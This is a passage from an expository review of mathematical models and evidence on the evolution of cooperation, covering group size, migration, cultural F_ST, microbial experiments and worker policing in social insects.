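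Sharing can also fail because people work less when others receive much of what they produce. If every group's output fell by the same percentage, the cooperators' share of the next generation wouldn't change. But if only group A shared, and its output fell by more than about 7%, cooperators would do worse overall than with no sharing, because group A, which contains most of them, would leave fewer offspring.

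Elites may exempt themselves from sharing rules. Alexander thought the real puzzle was why despotic societies survive, and noted that inequality had been greatest in societies of intermediate size. The sharing formula suggests one reason despotic societies survive. If the two defectors in group A were rulers who took from the pot without contributing, the group would still leave 22 offspring, so it would be no weaker at first. But cooperators would make up 69% of those offspring instead of 78%, and if the offspring stayed together, the next generation would produce about 6.5% less per member than under equal sharing. The damage would be smaller if rulers were as likely as anyone else to be cooperators, since their extra children would then include cooperators too.

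## How the number and size of groups set the threshold for cooperation

Bowles took the genetic differences between groups, F_ST, from field data. In a model that Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published in 2006, these differences arise by chance as groups grow and split. With n members per group and m groups, selection favours cooperators if

b/c > 1 + n/m

### Counting the steps to a takeover

At each step of the model, one individual in the whole population reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff. Cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by c and gives the other members of its group a benefit b to share. The offspring joins its parent's group. If this takes the group above n members, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits at random into two instead, and a randomly chosen group dies out, which keeps the number of groups at m. Cooperative groups are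 no less likely to die out than others, but they spread because their members reproduce faster, so the groups fill up and split more often.

Selection favours cooperators here if the descendants of a single cooperator among defectors have more than a 1 in nm chance of taking over the population, which is the chance for a mutant with no effect on fitness. This threshold is low, so most lone cooperators leave no lasting descendants even when selection favours them.

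The formula assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, which is called weak selection. It also assumes that splits are so rare that every group becomes all cooperators or all defectors before the next one. Under these assumptions, the threshold comes from counting steps. A cooperator's descendants must replace the other n − 1 members of the group, and at each step they have a disadvantage of c + b/(n − 1), because a cooperator pays the cost and doesn't receive its own benefit. The group's descendants must then replace the other m − 1 groups, with an advantage of b − c at each step. Cooperators are favoured if the advantages add up to more than the disadvantages:

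(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to 1 + n/m when there are many groups.

| Group size, n | Number of groups, m | 1 + n/m | 1 + n/(m − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 13.5 |

Cooperators benefit from small groups because there are fewer steps at which they lose, and from having many groups because this adds steps at which they win. Under the more exact formula, cooperation in a population of 100 requires a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.3 with 20 groups of five, but about 7.7 with five groups of 20.

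With a single group, there is no other group to replace, so defectors are favoured whatever the benefit. The simple formula, which would give a threshold of 1 + n here, doesn't apply to so few groups. Two groups are also too few for cooperation to be favoured, because the one replacement between groups is worth b − c, which is always less than (n − 1)c + b.

The threshold also depends on which group dies after a split. In *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, Böttcher and Nagler (2016) make groups with lower average fitness more likely to die. Each replacement between groups then favors cooperative groups in two ways, because they split faster and survive better, and the threshold falls to 1 + n/(2m − 3). For ten groups of ten, this is 1.59 instead of 2.25. Two groups can now be enough for cooperation, but only if b/c exceeds 1 + n.

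### The same threshold from relatedness

Traulsen and Nowak presented their result as group selection and asked whether kin selection theory could reproduce it. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) showed in *Group selection and kin selection* that it could. Splits are so rare that all members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time groups replace one another, so relatedness is 1 at that stage.

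Lehmann and colleagues also built a model in which all adults reproduce at once and then die, and whole groups compete in every generation. Relatedness in this model is below 1 (about 1 − (n − 1)/m when there are many groups), but the threshold is again 1 + n/m. Migration adds a term to the threshold in both models.

The threshold also matches the earlier condition from the Price equation, F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > c/(b − c), if the variance between groups is m/n times the variance within them. Chance produces roughly this ratio in the second model when there are far more groups than members per group. A sharing rule that reduces differences within groups by a fraction τ would therefore lower the threshold to about 1 + (1 − τ)n/m. With ten groups of ten, sharing half of everything would lower it from 2 to 1.5.

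### Luo's and Cooney's continuous models

In 2014 Shishi Luo introduced a model that becomes deterministic when there are infinitely many groups of infinite size. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators in every group. Groups copy themselves at a rate proportional to their share of cooperators, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen group. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, replaced these fixed rates with rates that depend on payoffs from games.

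Let f be the density of groups with a cooperator share of q. In such a group, π(q) is the defectors' payoff advantage and G(q) is the average payoff. Ḡ is the average of G over all groups, and λ now stands for the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. The population changes according to

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂q [q(1 − q) π(q) f] + λf [G(q) − Ḡ]

The first term moves groups towards fewer cooperators as defectors multiply inside them. The second increases the number of groups with above-average payoffs.

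Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, prove that cooperation survives if

λ > θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)]

and that defectors take over otherwise. Here θ measures how scarce nearly pure groups of cooperators are at the start. The proportion of groups with a defector share below y shrinks like y^θ as y approaches zero. If θ is 1, roughly 1% of groups have fewer than 1% defectors, and if θ is 2, roughly 0.01% do.

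Groups made up almost entirely of cooperators matter so much because they stay cooperative the longest. The defectors' share in such a group grows at a rate of π(1), so a group that is still nearly pure much later must descend from one that started with far fewer defectors. The share of starting groups with few enough defectors falls at a rate of θπ(1) as more time passes, while nearly pure groups copy themselves at a rate of λG(1). Cooperation survives if λG(1) − θπ(1) exceeds λG(0), the rate at which groups of defectors copy themselves.

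With the usual costs and benefits, π(1) is c and G(1) − G(0) is b − c, so the condition becomes b/c > 1 + θ/λ. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) likewise finds that the b/c needed for cooperation rises with θ and falls with λ. If b is 2, c is 0.5 and θ is 1, cooperation survives when λ is above 1/3. On average, 67% of members cooperate when λ is 1, and 93% when λ is 5.

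This resembles Traulsen and Nowak's threshold, with θ/λ in place of n/m, but the biology is different. In their model, a mixed group can become all cooperators by chance, and this happens more easily in small groups. In the continuous model, defectors increase in every mixed group, so mixed groups never become all cooperators. If no group starts close to all cooperators, θ is infinite and cooperation disappears however strong the competition between groups is.

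### When a mixed group does best

Some groups do best with a few defectors. Cooney cites experiments on yeast in which cooperators make an enzyme that breaks down sugar and defectors consume the products. Under some conditions, groups containing both types grew best. In the continuous model, even strong competition between groups doesn't favour the best mixture.

In a stable population, nearly pure groups of cooperators must remain a constant proportion of the total. Their advantage over the average group, λ[G(1) − Ḡ], therefore has to equal their losses to defection, θπ(1), which gives

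Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ

However large λ is, the population's average payoff can't exceed that of a group made up entirely of cooperators. In an example from Cooney and Mori, a group in which a fraction q of members cooperate has an average payoff of 2 + 1.5q − q². This is highest, at about 2.56, when 75% of members cooperate. As competition between groups intensifies, the population concentrates around groups with 50% cooperators, where the payoff is 2.5, the same as for pure cooperators. This composition is far from the best one, but its payoff is only about 2% below the maximum.

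The loss is greater when groups do best with an even mixture of cooperators and defectors. All-cooperator groups then do no better than all-defector groups, so G(1) − G(0) is zero. No value of λ reaches the threshold, and cooperation dies out.

In the simulations in *Beneficial laggards*, by contrast, selection at both levels can favour a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders, and free riders can even help a group by keeping its investment close to the best level. These simulations use a different game, in which cooperation brings little benefit until enough members contribute. Cooney's result therefore shouldn't be taken as a general limit on group selection.

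### Adding altruistic punishment

The defectors' advantage is smaller if cooperators punish them. Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, adapted earlier simulations by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson, in which pairs of groups compete and the winner's copy replaces the loser. Punishers cooperate, pay a fixed cost k₀ to be able to punish, and pay a further k whenever they meet a defector. The defector loses x. If a group has a share q of punishers and the rest are defectors, the defectors' advantage is

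π(q) = c + k₀ + k(1 − q) − xq

In a nearly pure group of punishers, this is c + k₀ − x. The k term drops out because there is almost nobody to punish. If a group's chance of winning depends on its share of punishers, the threshold for λ is θ(c + k₀ − x). With c = 0.5, k₀ = 0.1 and x = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2θ, compared with 0.5θ for cooperators who don't punish.

Once x exceeds c + k₀, a few defectors can no longer invade a group of punishers. Any competition between groups, however weak, then leads the whole population to punish, provided that some groups start with enough punishers. In the example, if x is 1 and k is 0.2, punishers must make up more than 67% of such a group. Punishment this strong can spread from a few groups to all of them, but the model doesn't explain how it became common in those few.

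Stronger punishment can also do harm if contests depend on average payoffs. Suppose that b is 2, c is 1.9, θ is 1, λ is 10 and punishing is free. The average payoff is 0.081 with no punishment, falls to 0.072 when x is 0.9, and rises to 0.1 when x is 1.9. In these contests, a group's chance of winning depends on its payoff relative to the range of possible payoffs. Moderate punishment gives mixed groups very low payoffs, which widens that range and makes the advantage of punishers over defectors matter less.

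When Cooney's simulations also included second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, average payoffs stayed close to the predictions for punishers and defectors alone.

### Group size and mutation rate

These models leave out mutation. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, simulate half a million replicators, which could be molecules, cells or organisms. They live in groups that split at random when they exceed n members, with no migration. Each replicator has a degree of altruism, which mutates by a small random amount with probability μ. Selection within groups and selection between groups balance when

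nμ^α = a constant

Altruism declines if groups are larger or mutation is more frequent than this, and increases if they are smaller or it is rarer. The exponent α determines how far a lower mutation rate can compensate for larger groups:

| α | Increase in group size that a tenfold drop in mutation offsets |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1/3 | 2.2 times |
| 1/2 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |

The law follows from the Price equation. At the balance, the variance between groups times the strength of between-group selection equals the variance within groups times the strength of within-group selection. Larger groups lose less variation by chance, so the variance within them is proportional to nμ. The variance between groups doesn't depend on n, and under fairly weak selection it is proportional to μ^(2/3). Setting the two sides equal gives α = 1/3.

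For a trait that varies by degrees, α falls to zero as selection becomes extremely weak, because mutation adds to both variances in the same proportion. For an all-or-nothing trait, α rises towards 1 as selection weakens, consistent with an older result by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Mutation between two types pushes every group towards an even mixture, which makes the groups more alike and their members more varied. Earlier simulations of simple cells by Takeuchi and colleagues gave an α of about 1/2.

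Under strong selection, the groups never reach a steady state. They grow and divide while altruism slowly declines, and then they shrink. Very rarely, a group that has shrunk to a few members becomes highly altruistic by chance and starts to grow again. All later groups descend from these survivors, which in effect have passed through a bottleneck.

### What a mediator would change

Each model gives a conflict mediator different parameters to act on.

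| Model | Condition for cooperation | Possible effects of a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and Nowak | b/c > 1 + n/m | A size limit lowers n; sharing reduces the defectors' advantage |
| Luo and Cooney | λ > θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)] | Punishment lowers π(1); founding groups from single cells lowers θ |
| Takeuchi and colleagues | nμ^α below a critical value | A size limit lowers n; more accurate copying lowers μ |

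Founding groups from single cells has the largest effect in the continuous model. Some groups then consist entirely of cooperators, so θ is zero and any competition between groups is enough for cooperation until mutation produces defectors.

The models disagree about the effect of group size. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperation needs a much higher benefit in ten groups of 100 than in ten groups of ten. In Takeuchi and colleagues' equations for a continuous trait under extremely weak selection, only the number of groups matters. The models seem to differ because Traulsen and Nowak eliminate whole groups at random, which also removes differences between groups. In Takeuchi and colleagues' simulations, a group disappears only when it runs out of members. Predicting the effect of group size would therefore require knowing how groups die.

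*The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models, including Traulsen and Nowak's and Luo's, let every group compete equally with every other. If groups competed mostly with their neighbours, and neighbours shared recent ancestors, cooperative groups would often displace other cooperative groups, and the thresholds for cooperation would be higher than these models predict.

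Small groups also have disadvantages that the formulas leave out. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* (Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli, 2021) notes that small daughter groups of microbes keep out defectors but may lack some of the species they depend on. In the simulations of humans in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, dividing a population into many small groups helped people cooperate within their groups, but each additional group reduced the share who cooperated with everyone by 1.2 percentage points.

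### Tests with microbes

Microbes suit experiments on these questions because they reproduce quickly and researchers can alter their genes. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, review work on *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium. Cooperating cells release pyoverdine, a molecule that collects iron for any cell nearby, but producing it slows their growth. Models of many separate populations predict that the overall share of cooperators can rise at first, because populations with more cooperators grow faster, then fall as defectors take over within populations. The experiments confirmed this pattern qualitatively.

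In the earlier example of two groups of ten, the cooperators' share also rises at first and then falls. If offspring stay in their parents' groups, it goes from 0.50 to 0.58 over three generations, then drops below 0.50 by the sixth. Mixing the survivors and founding new groups before the decline can preserve the gain. Cremer and colleagues discuss how repeating this cycle could maintain cooperation or allow it to evolve.

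These results support the idea that differences between groups can temporarily outweigh selection within them, but they don't test the formula 1 + n/m. The formula assumes that groups stay full until one type has taken over, so it doesn't apply to these bacteria, which can form new populations long before that. If it did apply, a thousand groups of a billion cells would require a benefit a million times the cost. Bacterial populations may start with only a few cells, and this founding number is probably more important than the final size, but Traulsen and Nowak's model has no separate parameter for it.

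The experiment with bacterial mats doesn't test the effect of the number of groups either, since Hammerschmidt and colleagues kept every population at eight lines. Takeuchi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet tested the scaling law in living organisms, but that evolution experiments could in principle do so.

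## Migration and mixing between groups

Traulsen and Nowak's threshold, b/c > 1 + n/m, assumes that nobody moves between groups. Movement makes groups more alike, so between-group selection has less variation to act on. Even a little movement can matter. If the two groups of ten with eight and two cooperators each send one randomly chosen member to the other, there is a 64% chance that the first group loses a cooperator and gains a defector. That leaves seven and three cooperators, and cooperation then declines instead of spreading. The opposite exchange, which leaves nine and one, has only a 4% chance.

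If the groups exchange a third of their members, they end up with six and four on average.

| Cooperators in the two groups | 8 and 2 | 7 and 3 | 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_ST | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Between-group change | +0.077 | +0.034 | +0.009 |
| Within-group change | −0.046 | −0.060 | −0.069 |
| Cooperator share, offspring | 0.531 | 0.474 | 0.440 |
| Sharing rate above which cooperators increase | 0 | 43% | 87.5% |

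Because the total variance stays the same, mixing weakens selection for cooperators and strengthens selection against them. At six and four, a sharing rule would have to remove more than 87.5% of the fitness difference between defectors and cooperators in the same group.

### Wright's island model

The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how different groups remain when migration continues for many generations. In his island model, many groups of equal size each receive a few migrants from the whole population in every generation. Migration makes the groups more alike, while chance differences in who reproduces make them less alike. For a gene that doesn't affect fitness, in organisms with two copies of each gene, F_ST settles near

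1/(1 + 4 × migrants per generation)

With one migrant per group per generation, F_ST is 0.20. With ten, it is about 0.02.

Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky (2008), in *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups*, use a version for organisms with one copy of each gene, which shows where the formula comes from. Pick a member of a group of n at random, then pick again from the whole group. With probability 1/n, both picks are the same individual. If they are different individuals, they share the group's previous relatedness only if neither has migrated. When a fraction d of individuals migrate, that has probability (1 − d)², so relatedness in the next generation is

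r′ = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n](1 − d)² r

It stops changing when

r = 1/[n − (n − 1)(1 − d)²]

When migration is rare, this is approximately 1/(1 + 2nd), where nd is the number of migrants. In organisms with two copies of each gene, the 2 becomes a 4 because each group has twice as many copies. For a given number of migrants, group size has little effect. Chance differences build up more slowly in a larger group, but the migrants also erase them more slowly because they make up a smaller fraction of the group.

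In groups of ten, the exact formula gives a relatedness of 0.37 with one migrant per generation and 0.24 with two. With the example's costs and benefits, cooperators need a relatedness above 0.25, so a second migrant would make it too low. Low migration isn't sufficient, though, because Wright's islands all stay the same size, and cooperation can't spread when group size is fixed.

### Moving alone and moving together

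Traulsen and Nowak also considered migration in their model of groups that split. If some offspring move to a randomly chosen group, cooperators need

b/c > 1 + z + n/m

Here z is the average number of migrants that a group sends out during its lifetime, whereas in Frank's models it was competitiveness. With ten groups of ten, one migrant per lifetime raises the threshold from 2 to 3, and five raise it to 7. Because z covers the whole lifetime, even rare migration adds up if groups last long.

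The extra term arises because a migrant's descendants have to take over the new group one member at a time. Defectors are better at this than cooperators, which in large groups puts cooperators at a disadvantage of about c per migrant. The cooperators' advantage when groups split, b − c, then has to exceed the sum of zc and the original (n/m)c.

Pichugin, Gokhale and colleagues (2015), in *Modes of migration and multilevel selection in evolutionary multiplayer games*, removed splitting altogether, so that a trait can reach other groups only through migrants. Cooperative groups are more productive and send out more of them. The researchers asked when a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a single defector. If each cooperator pays c and all n members share the benefit b equally, their formulas give these thresholds:

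| How members migrate | b/c must exceed | Ten groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 + (n − 1)m/(m − 1) | 11 |
| In pairs | (n − 1)m/(m − 1) | 10 |
| In a caravan | 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1) | 2 |

In a caravan, other migrants follow the first to the same group, as ants follow a chemical trail, until they take over that group. The effect is mathematically the same as one group splitting and replacing another.

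Migration by lone individuals can't support cooperation that leaves the cooperator worse off. In a group of n, a cooperator that gives up c to provide a benefit b gets b/n back, so it gains overall once b/c exceeds n. When individuals migrate alone, the b/c threshold for cooperation is always higher than n. Migrating in pairs lowers the threshold slightly. If there are more groups than members per group, this is just enough to support some cooperation that leaves the cooperator worse off.

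Cooperators also do better if their groups have a higher migration rate for some other reason. Suppose each unit of payoff raises fitness by about 10%, and there are ten groups of ten with the benefit and cost from the example. Lone migrants could then spread cooperation if the migration rate were at least 42% higher for cooperators than for defectors.

These thresholds apply to individuals that always cooperate or always defect. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) concludes that contingent altruism, by contrast, can spread from rarity at realistic group sizes and migration rates. Contingent altruists stop helping when too few others help, so they lose less in groups of defectors.

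### Where the founders come from

Groups can also mix when they form. If f founders come at random from the whole population, F_ST averages 1/f, or 0.10 for ten founders. But if all ten come from the same parent group, the new groups inherit the differences between their parents, and random sampling adds a little more. Starting from the groups of eight and two, F_ST would be 0.42. Having many founders therefore harms cooperation much less when they share a parent group.

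When founders come from a common pool, only their absolute number affects how much groups differ. Ryan (2016), in *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction*, points out that the variance of a sample depends on the sample's size and not on the size of the population it comes from. A thousand cells would be a tiny fraction of a large body, but groups each founded by that many cells from a common pool would be nearly identical.

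Some organisms have traits that prevent mixing. Certain sea squirts, sea anemones and fungi can distinguish their own tissue from that of genetically different neighbours. Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015), in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, interpret this as protection against free riders, which could otherwise enter a colony by fusing with it.

### Joining and copying successful groups

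People often move to groups that are doing well, and the effect on cooperation depends on whether they keep their old habits. Suppose that five typical members of group B, four defectors and one cooperator, join the more productive group A. If they keep their habits, A then has nine cooperators among 15 members and B has one among five. F_ST falls from 0.36 to 0.12, too low for cooperation to spread. If the newcomers instead adopt A's habits in the same proportions as its existing members, A has 12 cooperators among 15. The overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 65%, and F_ST falls only to 0.30, still high enough for cooperation to spread.

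Migration to successful groups can be a form of between-group selection. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* recommends a condition that Alan Rogers derived for this case. An altruistic trait spreads if the ratio of its cost to individuals to its benefit to the whole population is small enough relative to the share of variation that lies between groups.

Copying successful neighbours can help or harm cooperation, depending on which behaviour is copied. The most successful individuals in the example are the defectors in group A, with a fitness of 2.6. If members of B copied them, cooperation would decline, but if they copied A's most common behaviour, it would spread. Enforcement makes it harder for one person to adopt another group's norm. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*,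 note that someone who does so may break the local norm and suffer for it. To benefit, that person has to move, or most of the group has to switch at the same time.

### Cultural and genetic estimates of F_ST

Because migrants can change their habits but not their genes, cultural differences should survive migration better than genetic ones. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath tested this by comparing neighbouring countries, with cultural data from the World Values Survey. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* reports the ratio (1 − F_ST)/F_ST at the medians as 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes, which implies F_ST values of about 0.066 and 0.003.

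The last column of the table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperators would need without sharing or contests, which is 1/F_ST.

| Groups compared | Type | F_ST | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries, median | Cultural | 0.066 | 15 |
| Neighbouring countries, median | Genetic | 0.003 | 312 |
| Clans and territorial sections in Kenya | Cultural | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 |
| Ethnic groups in Kenya | Cultural | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 |
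| 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Genetic | At most 0.002 | At least 500 |
| Bowles's foragers, median | Genetic | 0.076 | 13 |

In most of these comparisons, groups differ much more culturally than genetically, but Bowles's estimate of genetic differences among foragers is higher than the cultural median for countries. Bell and colleagues doubted that neighbouring groups ever differed that much genetically, though they acknowledged that small ancestral populations may have differed more than modern nations do. In a passage reproduced in *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009), they argue that when winning groups absorb the members of failed groups, genetic differences can stay low while selection still acts on culture.

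The Kenyan figures come from Handley and Mathew's study of 759 herders, who answered questions about 49 social norms. Differences between clans of the same ethnic group were small, so most of the opportunity for cultural selection lay between ethnic groups. These figures are averages over many norms, but the threshold for cooperation depends on the F_ST of the cooperative behaviour itself.

Handley and Mathew also presented 16 scenarios in which one person could help or harm a stranger. Raising the cultural F_ST between the two people's groups from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that a herder would endorse cooperating. They take this as support for selection between cultural groups, since geographic distance had no significant effect of its own. But distance and cultural F_ST were correlated at 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. Norms about raiding are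 better evidence because they were less correlated with distance (0.63) and predicted cooperation most strongly. The Rendille, a small and militarily weak group, were an exception to the overall pattern. They were more willing to cooperate with the stronger Samburu than with another Rendille clan, which suggests that people also adjust their norms to their political interests.

*Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management* calculates F_ST for 44 practices among three regional groups of Californian wine growers. Businesses mix when staff change jobs or when one company copies another's model, as happens among AI firms.

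Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, show that F_ST sets the threshold for cooperation when every cooperator gives up the same amount to add the same benefit. When payoffs depend on how common a behaviour is, a higher F_ST can slow the spread of a trait that benefits groups. For example, a group that needs members with different skills can lose that mix when similar people are sorted together.

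### When group structure evolves with cooperation

Genes can influence both migration and the number of individuals that found a group. Powers, Penn and Watson (2011), in *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, simulated 1,000 asexual individuals with two genes. One gene determines whether an individual cooperates, and the other determines how many founders it prefers its group to have, from 1 to 40. Individuals with the same preference form groups at random, reproduce there for five generations and then return to a common pool. All start with a preference for 20 founders, and each mutation changes that preference by one.

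The preference for small groups has no direct effect on fitness. But selection favours cooperation more strongly in smaller groups, so the gene for this preference becomes associated with the gene for cooperation and spreads with it, much as Michod's germ-line gene does. When Powers and colleagues broke this association by assigning cooperators to groups without regard to their preferences, neither trait evolved.

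With the association intact, the population evolved towards groups with a single founder and almost complete cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors always do better than cooperators in their group, preferences for founding number drifted up and down until a preference for about five founders or fewer arose by chance and spread quickly. Above six founders, a slightly smaller group brought no more cooperation, so selection did not favour it. In a Snowdrift game, where cooperators do better than defectors when cooperators are rare, the founding number fell from the start.

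The difference comes from the variance between new groups, which is p(1 − p)/f, where p is the share of cooperators and f is the number of founders. The Snowdrift population began with about 17% cooperators, and the other population began with none. With 20 founders, the variance is 14 times as high at 17% cooperators as at 1%.

When Powers and colleagues gave larger groups a direct advantage, such as better defence against predators, chance no longer helped to lower founding numbers. These numbers stayed high in the Prisoner's Dilemma but still fell in the Snowdrift game. The model assumes that individuals can join groups of the size they prefer at no cost, and that sex never separates the two genes. Powers and colleagues expect selection for small groups to be weaker if individuals have less control over group size.

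Ryan found a similar barrier in simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation rose sharply as the number of founders fell from 64 to 32. With far more founders, chance outweighed selection and little changed. The barrier depends on the payoffs and the life cycle, so neither 6 nor 32 is a prediction for real organisms.

These models partly address the criticism that Michod and Roze's argument is circular, because they show how a one-cell bottleneck could evolve instead of assuming it. However, they also assume a regular group life cycle from the start.

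Dispersal can also evolve together with cooperation. In Hochberg and colleagues' model, defectors usually become the dispersers, especially when relatedness is high and the benefit-to-cost ratio is intermediate. Meerkats, for example, help less when they are preparing to leave their group. Migrants may therefore not be a random sample, which matters for estimates of mixing. If the groups of eight and two exchanged only defectors, their composition wouldn't change. Hochberg and colleagues describe their model as preliminary, and it leaves out most differences in competition between groups.

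Powers and colleagues propose testing their theory on biofilms, layers of bacteria that spread by releasing single cells or clumps. When iron is scarce, the bacteria benefit from sharing molecules that collect it, so selection should favour smaller clumps. When iron is plentiful, clumps should become larger over many cycles. A rapid change in clump size after the iron supply changes would suggest a direct response to the environment, while a delayed one would suggest evolution.

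## Worker policing in insects and whether it deters cheating

Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs so reliably that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. But few workers lay eggs at all. Biologists have long suspected that workers refrain because their eggs have almost no chance of surviving, which would mean that policing deters cheating as well as undoing it.

### Sons, brothers and nephews

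In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Workers in most species can't mate, but they have ovaries, so they can produce sons. According to *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant*, workers in 69 of 90 species studied produce some of the males in colonies with a queen.

Whether other workers gain by destroying these eggs depends on how many males the queen has mated with. In Frank's coefficients, a worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that she carries a given gene of his. It is 1 for her own son, because all his genes come from her, and 1/2 for the queen's son, because the worker inherited half of the queen's genes.

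Another worker's son gets half his genes from the queen, through his mother, and half from his mother's father. The chance that the first worker carries one of the queen's genes is again 1/2. She carries a gene from the father only if he is her father too, but then she is certain to carry it, because males have one copy of each gene and pass it to all their daughters. The chance that two workers share a father is 1 divided by the effective number of mates, so relatedness to another worker's son is

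½ × ½ + ½ × 1/mates = 1/4 + 1/(2 × mates)

| Effective number of mates | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each worker does best by producing her own sons. But when the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so selection favours destroying other workers' eggs. The queen gains from destroying workers' eggs however many mates she has had, because she is twice as closely related to her sons as to her grandsons.

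Worker policing can evolve without raising the group's output, unlike policing in Frank's general model. The threshold of two mates assumes that each worker's son replaces one queen's son, so the colony raises the same number of males either way. If each worker's son replaced only 0.8 of a queen's son, the threshold would rise to 3.3 mates.

### Egg removal in honeybees and tree wasps

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They chose honeybees because the queens mate with 10 to 20 males. They put worker-laid and queen-laid eggs into colonies with a queen and counted the survivors after 24 hours. In 24 trials, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. Because more than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, the effect of policing is best measured by relative survival. A worker-laid egg was 1.5% as likely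 to survive as a queen-laid egg, which makes policing 98.5% effective.

In *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) filmed egg laying in eight colonies for 16 hours each, whereas most early experiments of this kind moved eggs or workers between colonies. Workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours, 91% of worker-laid eggs were gone, compared with 4% of queen-laid eggs. The queen and the workers each did about half of the egg eating. They also attacked workers that were trying to lay and stopped about a fifth of the attempts.

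Tree wasp queens usually mate only once, so relatedness gives the workers no reason to police. In five cases, the attacking worker had just laid an egg herself. Some of the policing may therefore be competition for the chance to lay.

### Colony efficiency and dead eggs

Policing could also evolve in singly mated species if it made the colony more productive, for example by letting workers recycle the food in the eggs. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, show how small this gain can be. They follow a rare, dominant gene for policing. If the queen carries the gene, half of her daughters police, and if one of her mates carries it, the fraction is 1 divided by the number of mates. When policing doesn't affect output, the gene spreads if the queen produces a larger share of the males in colonies where she is the carrier than in colonies where a mate is. This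 gives the same threshold of two mates.

Small effects on colony output can reverse the result. Suppose the queen's share of the males rises steadily from 80% with no policing to 100% when every worker polices. By the formula of Olejarz and colleagues, policing would spread in colonies whose queen has one mate if full policing raised output by more than about 2.6%. It would fail to spread where the queen has three mates if full policing lowered output by more than about 1.3%. Olejarz and colleagues note that reliable measurements of such effects are scarce, so relatedness alone is a weak basis for predicting which species police.

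The evidence across species is mixed. Biologists have found worker policing in every multiply mated species they have studied, but also in about 20% of singly mated ones. Olejarz and colleagues object that researchers count policing in multiply mated species as support for the relatedness theory, but attribute it to other benefits in singly mated ones. They also point out that many studies infer policing from the rarity of workers' sons, which assumes that workers tried to lay eggs.

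In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers defend the relatedness theory with a comparison of 90 species. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. An earlier analysis of 50 species had found no effect of relatedness on who produced the males. Within one species, the Saxon wasp, a study of only nine colonies suggested that workers police more when their queen has mated several times, but a later study found no such pattern.

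Another proposal was that workers only remove dead eggs. Helanterä, Tofilski and colleagues (2006), in *Worker policing in the common wasp Vespula vulgaris*, found that 68% of worker-laid eggs hatched, compared with 82% of queen-laid eggs. Fungus on the combs from queenless colonies may have lowered the figure for worker-laid eggs. If workers removed only dead eggs, about 19% of adult males should be workers' sons, but an earlier study had found none among 171 males. In honeybees, workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone. Low viability may contribute slightly to the rarity of workers' sons, but it can't be the main explanation in either species.

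### When laying stops paying

Egg eating reduces what a worker gains by laying, though it doesn't stop her from laying again. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, modelled how this affects selection on laying. Because policing removes the net benefit of cheating, selection favours individuals that don't try to cheat, a result they call acquiescence. The model treats the level of policing as fixed and assumes that laying workers do no other work.

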